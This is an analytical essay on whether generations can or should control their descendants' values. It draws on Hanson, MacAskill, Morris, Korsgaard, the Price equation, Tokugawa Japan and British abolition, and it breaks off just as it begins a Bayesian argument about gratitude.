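# Value change across competing generations: can it be controlled, and should it be?

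## What the dispute is about and how values change

Later generations often care about things their ancestors ignored and reject things their ancestors held sacred. Philosophers, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether a generation can control what later generations value, and whether it should try.

Whether people can control value change and whether they should are separate questions, so someone can think control is possible but wrong, or desirable but impossible. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks control is mostly infeasible and would be unfair to descendants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks unguided evolution could remove much of what people care about, so humanity must bring it under control, perhaps through a singleton (a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level). The philosopher William MacAskill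 thinks lasting control may soon be possible. He wants people to keep their options open because he fears lock-in, in which some values stay dominant for a very long time and hardly anyone can change them. C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, argued in the 1940s that a generation with the power to design its successors' values would be a tyrant over them.

Some of the disagreement is about how much control people have in mind. The philosopher Regina Rini (2015) points out that every generation already shapes its children's morals through parenting and school. She thinks gene editing might extend that influence by shifting something like a person's readiness to trust, rather than by programming a belief. But no generation has had precise and lasting control. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), gives three reasons for this: people die, they cannot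 precisely determine the values of those who replace them, and they cannot build institutions that reliably pursue their goals afterwards. He thinks new technology could remove all three limits.

Hanson is much more doubtful. In *Regulating Infinity* (2014) he wrote that humanity was not capable of the coordination that useful control would require, and that control might not be worthwhile anyway. His later essay *AI is Acceleration* uses history as the default forecast: descendants have consistently changed their values over their ancestors' objections, and stopping them would take "unprecedented powers over descendants". That record is good evidence about the tools people have had so far, but weaker evidence about future ones. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves wildly but still settles in a slot. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't indicate when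 history would settle.

Rini gives reasons for and against trying to shape successors' values. If people can make their successors more caring or less racist, it seems odd to refuse, especially since some moral projects take several generations to finish. But present attitudes may be wrong, and it would be absurd to be confident about, say, the ethics of media that no one will invent for a century. People who already benefit from existing power structures will probably be the ones using the new tools. And successors may resent an influence they cannot escape. Hanson puts the last worry more harshly in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), which counts AI systems among humanity's descendants and equates total "alignment" (making an AI system's aims match those its makers intend or would endorse) with enslavement or mind control.

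A reader asked Rini how this differs from teaching moral philosophy, which also affects the future. She replied that people have already accepted the comparatively small effects of teaching, while the new methods will probably be more effective. This makes the objection a matter of degree, so the main question is how much room successors keep to disagree.

### Values, means and reflection

In this report, values are ends, the things an agent or a culture cares about for their own sake. Means are things it wants for the sake of something else. A farmer who wants six children to work the land wants them as a means, while a farmer who thinks a childless life is a failed life wants children as an end. If both farmers get a tractor, only the first has a new reason to want a smaller family.

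The distinction is harder to apply to history, because historians can usually find out how many children people had but not why. People also come to value for its own sake what was first valued as a means. For example, parents teach thrift because harvests fail, and grandchildren who have never gone hungry find waste shameful in itself.

Value change is any difference between the values of one generation and those of a later one, whatever the cause. Writers on AI often use a related term, "value drift", more loosely. In *Value Drift*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, the term covers any change over time in the goals of a person or an AI system, often an unintended one.

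Endorsement on reflection is the approval someone would give after learning the facts and thinking the matter through. It can differ greatly from a first reaction. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, suggests that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion, sexual freedom and gender equality. They probably would be at first, but nobody can test what they would think after living in modern society for ten years and hearing the case for its values. Reflection may not even lead to a single answer, since the order in which people meet arguments can affect what they conclude.

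### Four causes of value change

Argument changes values when people meet a reason they cannot answer and revise what they care about. Most parties to this dispute would like argument to be the main cause of value change, but few think it has been. MacAskill told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the merits of moral arguments are one force on culture among many, and "a weak force". Hanson, reviewing MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that expert deliberation has been a large force. They roughly agree about the past, but disagree about whether anyone could safely give argument more weight. MacAskill wants a long period of debate before humanity takes irreversible steps, and Hanson fears the central power that would have to hold competition back in the meantime.

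Changed circumstances can shift values even when no one has been persuaded by an argument. Rini's example is digital media, where generations already disagree about whether sampling and remixing count as theft, and where the technology involved was at most thirty years old when she wrote. Hanson generalizes the point in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He argues that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed over the last 100,000 years at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three claims hold, our descendants will soon have quite different values with or without AI. The second claim seems the weakest, since nobody has a good way to measure the speed of cultural change over such a long period.

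How much human values can change is also in dispute. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases a debate in which Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, suggested that biology may limit which values humans can come to hold. Hanson answered that the main lesson of anthropology is how extremely human values vary. Both could be right, since known cultures could vary widely and still all fall within a biological limit.

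Selection changes which values are common because the holders of some values survive, multiply or attract imitators more than others do. This can happen without anyone changing their mind. MacAskill's book, as quoted in Hanson's review, lists several ways it happens: one culture can conquer others, attract immigrants, cope better with a new environment, or grow faster in population.

Drift is value change that selection does not guide. Taken literally, that would include persuasion by argument, so the word is most useful for change that neither argument nor circumstance explains, such as change from copying errors, fashions, or the chance of which teacher a village got. Such change can look purposeful, and even a real trend can end. Tomasik imagines a mammal 50 million years ago that charts its ancestors' lengthening tails and concludes that tails will lengthen forever. People who extrapolate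 the widening moral concern of the last few centuries may be making the same mistake.

Observing a single change in values seldom shows what caused it. Rini notes that temperance was a moral crusade in America a century ago and has nearly vanished. Perhaps its supporters lost the argument, drinking became less harmful, the families that cared most had fewer children, or the enthusiasm faded. The cause matters to whether value change should be controlled, because good argument gives a change some claim to endorsement on reflection and conquest does not.

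### Inheritance without genes

Selection on values requires that people inherit values in some way, and they do so largely by learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives a typical definition from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who define culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others of their species through teaching, imitation and other social learning. A child can learn a language, a way of cooking and a sense of what is shameful in this way.

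Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that the differences affect how many successors they leave, and that successors resemble those they came from. Genes can produce this resemblance, and so can teaching. Darwin applied the idea to language, where shorter and easier words tend to displace their rivals. The general scheme works wherever the entities of one generation give rise to similar entities in the next. One reader of *AI is Acceleration* objected that biologists define adaptation in terms of DNA and generations, and that culture has neither, but the scheme is broader than that definition.

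Copying errors are a more serious difficulty. Someone who tries to bake a sponge cake after eating one will rarely reproduce the recipe. If people copy values that inaccurately, selection may have nothing stable to act on. Joseph Henrich and Boyd responded with a model in which learners have a conformist bias, an exaggerated tendency to adopt whatever is most common around them.

A simple example shows why this helps. Suppose 80% of adults hold a norm, and a child misjudges any given adult's view one time in ten. If each child copies one adult at random, 74% of the children adopt the norm, and the share falls towards 50% over many generations. If each child instead looks at three adults and follows the view most of them seem to hold, 83% adopt it. The norm survives even though the children are no better at reading individual adults, but conformity would preserve a cruel norm just as well.

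Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin reject the whole approach. They argue that culture has no real counterpart to reproduction or natural selection, and that the analogy leaves out power relations and the particular histories that explain cultural change. Part of this seems right. People choose, reinterpret and combine what they learn, and someone may come to believe in God through a whole community rather than one identifiable "parent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that it is often unclear whether selection explains more than ordinary history does. I think these objections set a burden of proof but don't refute the approach. Anyone who credits selection with a change in values has to show the variation, the resemblance and the unequal success, not merely that one value replaced another.

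### The Price equation

George Price, an American population geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the trait of each member of the older generation, for instance 1 if the person holds some value and 0 if not. That person leaves $w$ successors, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$. $\Delta z$ is the average trait of a person's successors minus the person's own. $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in the population's average trait, $\bar{z}$, from the older generation to the younger. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$, is positive when people with a high $z$ tend to leave more successors, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the older generation.

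The younger generation's average is $\mathrm{E}(w(z + \Delta z))/\bar{w}$, because a person with more successors counts for more. Subtracting the old average $\bar{z}$ and substituting $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \mathrm{E}(wz) - \bar{w}\bar{z}$ gives the two terms. The first is the selection term, and the second measures how faithfully traits are passed on.

For example, a population might consist of two groups of 100 adults each. Everyone in the first group holds value X and nobody in the second does, so X starts at 50%. The first group has three children per adult and the second has two. If all the children keep their parents' values, 300 of the 500 children hold X, which is 60%. In the equation, $\bar{w}$ is 2.5 and the covariance is $1.5 - 2.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so the first term is $0.25/2.5 = 0.10$, or +10 percentage points.

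If a fifth of the first group's children abandon X, only 240 of the 500 children hold it, or 48%. $\Delta z$ is −0.2 for the first group and 0 for the second, so $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ is $0.5 \times 3 \times (-0.2) = -0.3$, and the second term is $-0.3/2.5 = -0.12$, or −12 points. X's share falls from 50% even though the first group has 50% more children per head. The share would stay at 50% if one in six of the first group's children abandoned X.

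The equation is an identity, so it holds for any numbers and can't forecast anything by itself. A positive first term also doesn't prove that selection caused the change. If a flood happened to spare the first group, the covariance would be positive by luck, and the change would be random drift. Still, separating the two terms helps in thinking about control. Tomasik makes much the same distinction between changes in individuals' goals and shifts in power among individuals whose goals stay fixed. A generation that taught its values perfectly would bring the second term to zero without affecting the first, so the mix of values could still change.

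Anyone who wants to control a whole society's values therefore has to manage both what successors learn and whose successors multiply. Hanson made a similar point about AI in a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*. Either every team that designs AI systems must give them good values, or the first team to succeed must do so and then stop all the others. He doubted this was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power that even an attempt would need.

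### What spreads and what is good

The arithmetic in the example is the same whatever X is, whether kindness to strangers or a taste for cruelty. A trait is adaptive if it helps a culture or lineage persist and spread in its particular environment. Calling a trait adaptive does not mean that it is good. MacAskill likewise points out that a society's higher fertility or faster economic growth does not imply moral superiority.

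Claims about which values spread are easily confused with claims about which values are good. In Quillette, Hanson warns readers that if their instincts tell them to fight their strange AI descendants, they are making "a huge evolutionary mistake", because selection in general favours instincts to favour one's descendants. This may well be true as a claim about which instincts spread, but it gives readers who do not already care about spreading no reason to feel differently. It is equally mistaken to think a value is better because it lost out. Adaptiveness still matters as a means, because a good value cannot guide anyone's actions if nobody is left to hold it.

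## From foraging to farming to industry

If competition has reshaped human values, the evidence should be easiest to find around the two largest changes in how people have lived: the spread of farming, which began a little over 10,000 years ago, and the industrial revolution. The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris thinks values changed deeply both times, for practical reasons.

*Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* starts with a scene Morris saw in a Greek village in 1982. An old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him, bent under a heavy sack. A student asked why she wasn't riding, and the man answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks the man held the values of a farming society, and that his own surprise came from growing up in one that runs on coal, gas and oil.

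### Energy and values

Morris finds three broad systems of values in the last 20,000 years and compares them only on attitudes towards hierarchy and violence. Foragers, who live on wild plants and animals, mostly value equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers mostly approve of hierarchies of rank, wealth and sex, and tolerate less violence. People in fossil-fuel societies mostly favour equality, though they accept larger gaps in wealth than foragers do, and they tolerate very little violence.

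His explanation is that each way of getting energy favors a different kind of society. Ranalli (2016) outlines the argument in *Fueling Value Change*, a review of the book. Foragers move too often to accumulate many possessions, and anyone bullied by a would-be chief can leave and camp elsewhere. Farmers have to stay near their fields and produce most when they divide up the work, so rulers can control them more easily. Farming societies whose members accepted hierarchy had the strongest economies and armies. Fossil fuels then gave an advantage to societies that allowed more individual initiative.

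In *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), Morris says that energy only sets the benefits and drawbacks of what people decide. He doesn't think it forces them to hold particular values. A band in the Kalahari could try to live like the court of Louis XIV, but it would do badly. In nineteenth-century Britain, people noticed that the country was doing well under a parliament, and some concluded that it would do better if more men could vote. On Morris's account, nobody needed to understand the whole process, because the societies that guessed right prospered.

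### How good is the evidence?

Most of Morris's evidence comes from archaeology, anthropology and written history. The figures for foragers are rough. According to Andrew Neather's review, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, foragers captured 4,000 to 8,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day, and Morris thinks at least 10% of them died violently. Archaeologists have only bones and tools from ancient foragers, and the foragers whom anthropologists have met lived on land that farmers didn't want, so they may not be typical. The evidence about farmers is more convincing. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, and many of their descendants ended up with kings, nobles and strict rules for women. That would be unlikely to happen so often by chance.

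Morris also ran a statistical test on present-day countries. According to a review by the economist Alberto Bisin, *The Evolution of Value Systems* (2017), Morris compared the share of each country's economy that lies outside farming with the country's score on a World Values Survey scale, which runs from traditional to secular attitudes about religion, family and authority. The two were correlated, but the R² was only 0.24, meaning that the non-farm share accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

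Even that overstates the support for Morris. Bisin points out that the correlation comes mostly from a few countries that score as traditional and where farming is more than a fifth of the economy. Values vary widely among the more industrial countries, so industry may make secular values possible without making them likely. The survey also includes no foragers, so the test doesn't cover the change from foraging to farming.

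The cause could also run the other way. Bisin argues that habits such as hard work, saving and enterprise helped create open institutions in England, which then helped those habits spread. He also argues that villages with ranks and religious beliefs seem to have developed alongside farming, whereas Morris's model requires farming to come first. Morris concedes in the interview that there is "a lot of room still to argue" about the cause, though he considers the correlations very strong.

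Bisin's theoretical objection matters more for the question of control. If parents work hard to pass on their own values, the values a society ends up with will depend partly on the values it started with. Two societies with the same technology can therefore settle on different values and keep them. If he is right, technology rules out some values and leaves people a choice among the rest.

Ranalli finds other gaps in Morris's account. It leaves out herding peoples, whose warriors became the ruling class over farmers in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China, India and Persia, and who prized honour, toughness and loyalty. Many farming societies also did without slavery, which Morris calls "functionally necessary" to them. Trading cities such as Athens and Venice had rather modern values long before people burned much coal. Morris attributes those values to the extra energy that trade brought in. Ranalli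 offers a simpler explanation, that a merchant society, however much energy it captures, gives people room for ambition, lets them rise in rank, encourages free thinking and needs law that is accountable to its citizens. The way people organize work and trade probably explains more about their values than the amount of energy they capture.

### Korsgaard on useful values

Morris suggests that if energy shapes values, philosophers who look for one correct system of values are wasting their time, and people will drop today's values once those values stop being useful.

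The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) replied in the same volume with *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*. She separates the values that a society's members hold from the values that people ought to hold. Morris rejects this distinction, but Korsgaard argues that the people in his history depend on it. A peasant obeys the king because he thinks obedience is right. If he thought only that obedience helps farming societies produce grain, he would have a reason to want his neighbours to obey, but little reason to obey when nobody was watching. Values can help a society in the way Morris describes only if the people who hold them think they are more than useful.

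This doesn't refute his causal claim, since selection can spread a sincere belief as easily as a cynical one. But it undermines the conclusion about philosophers. Learning that equality suits industrial societies doesn't tell someone whether to go on valuing it. Ranalli points out a related mistake. Morris argues that people who had to choose a society without knowing their place in it (John Rawls's test of justice) would choose hierarchy in a farming world. Ranalli replies that a society like Rome was certainly durable, but that this would be little comfort to anyone who turned out to be a slave there.

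Korsgaard's argument also suggests how value change could lead to more value change. People who come to see one of their values as a tool will give it up when they find a better tool. If many people believed Morris, their values might become easier to change than those of the farmers he describes.

### Hanson's version

Robin Hanson, who had given a similar account for years, reviewed the book in Overcoming Bias' *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*. He agrees that foragers and farmers had distinctive values and that selection produced them. Both groups were so poor that a small advantage could decide which of two neighbours survived. Foraging lasted many thousands of generations and farming only a few hundred, but the history of farming is full of cultures that replaced others through war and famine. The farming communities that lasted taught obedience, piety, conformity and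 hard work, and they replaced foragers.

Hanson doesn't think the same explanation works for the industrial era. It has lasted less than a dozen generations, most people are now too rich for poverty to have much selective effect, and its wars killed too few people to change which values are common. He also cites research on the World Values Survey, which found that recent changes in values came mostly from the same people changing their minds as they got richer, not from successful nations displacing others or from some people having more children than others. In terms of the Price equation, if each person counts as his or her own successor, nearly all of that change is in the second term rather than the selection term.

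Hanson guesses that human values have always depended on wealth. Fear and scarcity made farmers conform, and as those pressures fade, people partly return to something like forager values. In Lantz's paraphrase of his conversation with Katja Grace, people today are extreme farmers at work, where they accept bosses and rules, and foragers at home, where they want votes, travel, art and sexual freedom.

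The evidence for the return is thin, though the theory is appealing. Farming-era aristocrats provide a rough test because they were rich. Many of them did like art, travel and affairs. But as Ranalli notes, the warrior classes were much keener on hierarchy than the farmers below them, which is unsurprising given their position. Wealth by itself therefore doesn't make people egalitarian. The wide spread of values among industrial countries is also hard for Hanson's theory to explain, so something besides wealth must determine how far a society moves.

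If Hanson is right about industry, competition explains the change in values from foraging to farming much better than the change from farming to industry. Modern values would then depend on a period of unusual wealth and weak competition, and could disappear if either ended. Hanson expects them to disappear in a future where competition pushes wages back down to subsistence.

### Growth and the speed of change

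Hanson expects values to change faster as economic growth speeds up. In Lantz's paraphrase of a conversation with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, Hanson says the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years in the foraging era and every 1,000 years in the farming era, and now doubles every 15 years. If a generation is 30 years, the economy grew by less than 0.01% per generation in the foraging era and by about 2% in the farming era, and now quadruples each generation.

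He reasons that growth changes the conditions people live in, and that values adapt to those conditions. Farming life changed so little between generations that what people taught their grandchildren still worked. Conditions now change so much within a lifetime that people grow old in a world their upbringing didn't prepare them for.

The link between economic growth and value change can't be tight, though. Suppose values changed by a fixed amount each time the economy doubled. One generation today would then see as much change as farmers saw in 2,000 years. Foragers would have needed 500,000 years for that, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. Yet forager societies differ a good deal from one another, and Morris told Wiblin and Harris that he was most struck by how much human values vary, even between communities that live close together. So values must have changed a lot with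 almost no growth.

By Hanson's own account, selection on values has been weakest in the period with by far the fastest growth, so faster change doesn't mean stronger selection. His figures support a forecast that descendants will have different values, but they don't show that competition will determine those values. That claim depends on his separate prediction that competition will become fierce again.

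Mowshowitz thinks people can already barely keep up with change. According to Lantz, Hanson replies that the economy could double every year and "we" would still adapt, where "we" means whichever actors dominate the economy at the time. This is much less reassuring than it first appears, because an economy can adapt while most of the people in it lose what they care about.

### Could anyone have refused?

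Farming probably made most people worse off, at least for a long time, so its spread is puzzling. Bisin describes two mechanisms that Morris's account relies on. Intensive farming destroyed the habitats of wild plants and animals, so each new field left the remaining foragers with less to eat. Farmers also had more children, and each family bore only part of the harm from the crowding its extra children caused. Families could therefore each choose sensibly and still end up with a life that few of them would have picked.

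Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that humanity has never controlled its future in any strong sense. Nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, or that states, slavery and strict gender roles should follow. He thinks no generation can really choose the future while competition is strong or random drift is large. He also thinks changes in values mostly followed changes in technology. He estimates that if technology and the economy had stood still, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed from the average society of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it actually did.

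Garfinkel grants that some differences last for other reasons. A commenter pointed out that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even though southern China has a similar climate and similar crops. Garfinkel agreed that such variation can matter a great deal and last for more than a thousand years, but he doubts that it explains as much as technology does over longer periods.

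Foragers had no government that could have banned farming, but Japan had rulers who could restrict a technology, and its history with firearms is a popular example of what happens when rulers try. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Warlords used them to great effect in the civil wars of the following decades. Noel Perrin, in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), argues that Japan then gave up an advanced weapon, which almost no other society has done. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, required gunsmiths to have a government licence and kept orders small. Perrin thinks the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. The sword was also the badge of their rank.

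This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports, and ten years later British warships bombarded the city of Kagoshima. The shogunate and the regional lords rushed to buy modern rifles and cannon, and two of the best-armed domains led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new government, run largely by former samurai, began conscripting commoners in 1873. In 1876 it ended the samurai's stipends and banned most of them from wearing swords in public. Members of the ruling class dismantled their own order because they thought Japan would otherwise lose its independence.

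Historians have serious doubts about the first half of this story. The lords kept their guns, and samurai continued to train with them. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. Japan also fought no major war between the 1630s and the 1850s. An army at peace has little reason to buy new weapons, so peace may explain much of what Perrin calls giving up the gun.

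So Japan is poor evidence that a government can suppress a useful weapon through force of will. The second half of the story is better supported. The shoguns had defeated their rivals at home and had no dangerous enemy abroad, and under those conditions they maintained a social order for over two hundred years. Once foreign competition returned, it was gone within 25 years. Guns are a means, so a samurai could buy a rifle without changing anything he cared about for its own sake. But he couldn't keep a society in which birth decided who fought, because armies of conscripts with rifles could beat it.

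### Did core values change?

All of this might be consistent with human values hardly changing. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suggests that instrumental values change a lot while a set of core values, such as experiencing happiness, stays much the same. Mowshowitz gives the example of ancient worship, much of which was a kind of trade. An ancient Greek who learned that sacrifices to Apollo brought no practical benefit might stop caring about them. Hanson answers that people in the past cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that most people don't experience their attitudes to marriage, family, nation and war as means to an end.

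Hanson also asks how abstract a core value may be. Someone might not mind losing a particular song as long as hip hop survives, or losing hip hop as long as there is music, or losing music as long as people enjoy something difficult and skilful. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. This is a good objection, because how much values changed between foraging and farming can range from not at all to almost completely, depending on how abstractly they are described. Both foragers and farmers cared about fairness, but for many foragers it meant sharing the meat, and for many farmers it meant that lords and peasants each did their duty. Grace replies that people have reason to preserve whatever they actually value, even if they can't say exactly what it is. That may be true, but it doesn't help measure how much values have changed.

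Hanson's theory gives Grace some support. If wealth is taking people back to forager values after 10,000 years of farming, something in them must have lasted throughout. Farming would have changed how people behaved and what they sincerely believed, but not their disposition to submit when life is dangerous and relax when it is safe. Ranalli likewise finds a drive to dominate, a drive to resist domination, and a wish for security and autonomy in every era. Morris himself accepts that concerns with fairness, justice and preventing harm recur in every culture.

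*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), by Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, is the best-known attempt to test for shared values across cultures. They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, which predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They searched about 600 ethnographic sources on 60 societies that earlier researchers had chosen as well documented and culturally distinct, and recorded whether each source described these behaviours as morally good or bad.

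They found 962 moral judgements, and 961 of them were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, about equally often in every region of the world. Where a value didn't appear, the ethnographer may just not have written about it.

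This is strong evidence against the idea that human moralities have nothing in common. It is of little use for judging Morris's claim, because Curry and his colleagues recorded whether people approved of a behaviour, not how much weight they gave it. A forager band that mocks boastful hunters and a kingdom that worships its ruler could both approve of deferring to superiors and of sharing fairly, and so get the same score. People who think it good to help their group can also disagree about who belongs to it. Most of the sources describe societies of roughly the last two centuries, so they can't show what anyone valued 10,000 years ago.

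The study can't separate ends from means either. People may value cooperation for its own sake or because they need each other's help, and an ethnographer would usually record the same approval in both cases. Selection could also explain the agreement, since groups whose members despised bravery and mutual aid would not have lasted long, whatever technology they used. In that case, people everywhere have kept these values because they have always depended on one another, and descendants who didn't need each other's help might not keep them.

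## The abolition of slavery and what ancestors would approve

The abolition of slavery is probably the most commonly cited example of moral progress. In 1750 slavery was legal throughout Europe's American colonies, and almost nobody in power questioned it. It is now illegal in every country, although people still practise it in secret. Anyone who calls this progress rather than just change needs some idea of what caused it and by whose standards it was an improvement.

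Most of the debate about causes concerns Britain. Campaigners in London founded a society against the slave trade in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. In 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire and paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation. The Royal Navy spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trading.

### Why Britain turned against slavery

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped pay for the industrial revolution, and that the new industrial interests then destroyed slavery because they no longer needed it. In *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy (2023) separates two claims in this argument: that Britain's West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable, and that free-market ideas gained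 ground after American independence. Historians refuted the claim of declining profits in the 1970s, but the claim about free-market ideas lasted longer.

Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) did much to refute Williams. It argued that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament banned the slave trade, and that public pressure forced Britain to act against its own economic interest. Drescher used trade statistics because Williams had relied heavily on them. According to The New York Review of Books, they show that Britain's trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The West Indian share of British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long decline began well after 1807. But trade isn't the same as profit, and some historians still think a glut of sugar had weakened the planters by 1807.

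Public pressure also needs explaining. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that people in most societies could see that slavery was wrong but accepted it as how the world worked. The American Revolution made it useful to say that slavery was wrong. American patriots blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American planters. After losing the war, Britain's elite wondered what had gone wrong with the empire, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue. Evangelicals hoped it would make piety fashionable, and Quakers used it to strengthen their identity as a group. Thomas Clarkson, who was 27 when the society was founded and became the campaign's most important figure, hoped to make his name. Brown doesn't think these motives made any of them insincere.

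Brown told 80,000 Hours that the campaign's victories depended largely on political changes that had nothing to do with slavery. The ministry that banned the trade took office after William Pitt died in 1806, and it lasted only about a year. Parliament passed the Reform Act of 1832 for other reasons, but the act brought in members more willing to listen to abolitionists. It also helped that most Britons who signed petitions against slavery had nothing to lose by it.

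Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. That is good evidence against the crudest economic explanation of abolition, but Williams's argument requires only that other rich people no longer wanted to protect the slaveholders. Drescher's figures are stronger evidence against Williams, because they suggest that abolition was economically bad for Britain as a whole.

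### What competition explains

If Williams was right, abolition looks much like the changes in Morris's account of farming and industry. The economy changed, new interests won, and moral opinion followed. If Drescher was right, Britain took on a moral commitment that cost it money, and its rivals didn't overtake it as a result. On that view, competition was weak enough to allow abolition but didn't cause it. Brown also describes competition for a reputation for virtue, between Britons and Americans and among religious groups. This competition rewards people for acting on values their audience already admires.

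Competition between states explains more about how abolition spread. By 1815 Britain had helped defeat Napoleon, and it could then push Portugal, France and the Netherlands to stop trading slaves across the Atlantic. Brown's view that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure is closer to the truth for this trade, but too strong for slavery as a whole. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rebelled in 1791 and won their own freedom.

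Opposition to slavery spread because Britain, the strongest naval power, happened to hold that value, though it hadn't made Britain strong. A value can spread in a similar way when a flood happens to spare the people who hold it. France had abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802, so a French victory might have spread quite different values.

### Might slavery have lasted?

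In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wants people to look for choices whose effects are "significant, persistent, and contingent" (quoted in City Journal). An effect is contingent if it probably wouldn't have happened anyway. He thinks abolition was "at least arguably" contingent (quoted in *Reclaiming Moral Capital*), and that slavery might have survived if a fairly small group of activists had not campaigned against it. If so, societies don't automatically become kinder as they grow richer and more technically advanced, and what people do when values are unsettled can matter for centuries.

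Brown agrees with much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that the campaign had no real precedent, and that in 1750 nothing suggested where things would stand in 1850. But he thinks the unlikely part was the movement's start. Once the movement existed, some law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely, because campaigners could keep trying until political conditions favored them. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown emphasizes the unusual circumstances after the American war, while MacAskill emphasizes the choices that activists made. The difference matters for modern reformers because they can imitate Clarkson's persistence but can't create circumstances like Britain's loss of its American colonies.

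The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2*, objects that MacAskill tells a story about moral persuasion and neglects revolution, war and the money paid to slaveholders. In the chapter, MacAskill singles out the Quaker Benjamin Lay but doesn't mention Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolt in Saint-Domingue. He also says little about the many cultures that did without slavery. In a passage Schliesser quotes, MacAskill defends his approach by arguing that enslaved people's resistance needs no special explanation, whereas it is surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it.

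That is a reasonable way to study the origins of the British campaign, but it doesn't show that slavery would have lasted without the campaign. Enslaved people destroyed slavery by force in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), then the richest slave colony in the Americas, and the United States ended it through a civil war. Other revolts might have succeeded later, but Haiti's was the first to overthrow slavery permanently in a whole country, after thousands of years of failed revolts.

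Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested to Brown that rising wealth and education would eventually have turned people against slavery. Brown rejected this completely. He pointed out that the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and that Rome was rich and had enormous numbers of slaves. These examples are weaker than they look, because most people in those societies were poor, and the theory is about what happens when ordinary people become rich. Nazi Germany is a better counterexample. It was industrial and well educated, and by 1944 it had more than seven million foreign workers, most of them there against their will.

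Machines would not have removed every reason to own people. Brown says the typical slave in history was a girl or a child rather than a strong man, and that owners have used slaves for sex, as soldiers, as officials and as a display of wealth. So the timing and form of abolition probably depended on chance. The claim that slavery might never have ended is harder to support. Brown says only that it could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and he warns that nobody can prove or disprove claims of this kind.

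### The argument from gratitude

Whatever ended slavery, almost everyone is glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix their values permanently, which suggests an argument against fixing our descendants' values. A reader's comment on Hanson's essay *Abstraction Worsens Drift* argues that people in 1500 would have hated the idea of women voting and owning land, yet we would hardly be better off if they had frozen their culture, and that our own generation is no different. Hanson had made a similar point in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. He thinks that people who understood what changes were coming would have voted against most of them, so if change has been good on the whole, that is partly because people didn't foresee it.

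In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, an essay on Hanson's charge that fear of AI is a kind of prejudice, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this appeal to gratitude fails. Nearly anyone will be glad that the process that produced their values didn't produce different ones. Suppose we mistakenly created descendants who wanted to maximize suffering. They would be glad that we hadn't controlled the future more carefully, because more careful control would have meant less suffering, but their gladness would be no evidence of whether we had done well.

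Bayes' rule shows why. Let "better" mean that values changed for the better, "worse" that they changed for the worse, and "glad" that the descendants are glad of the change:

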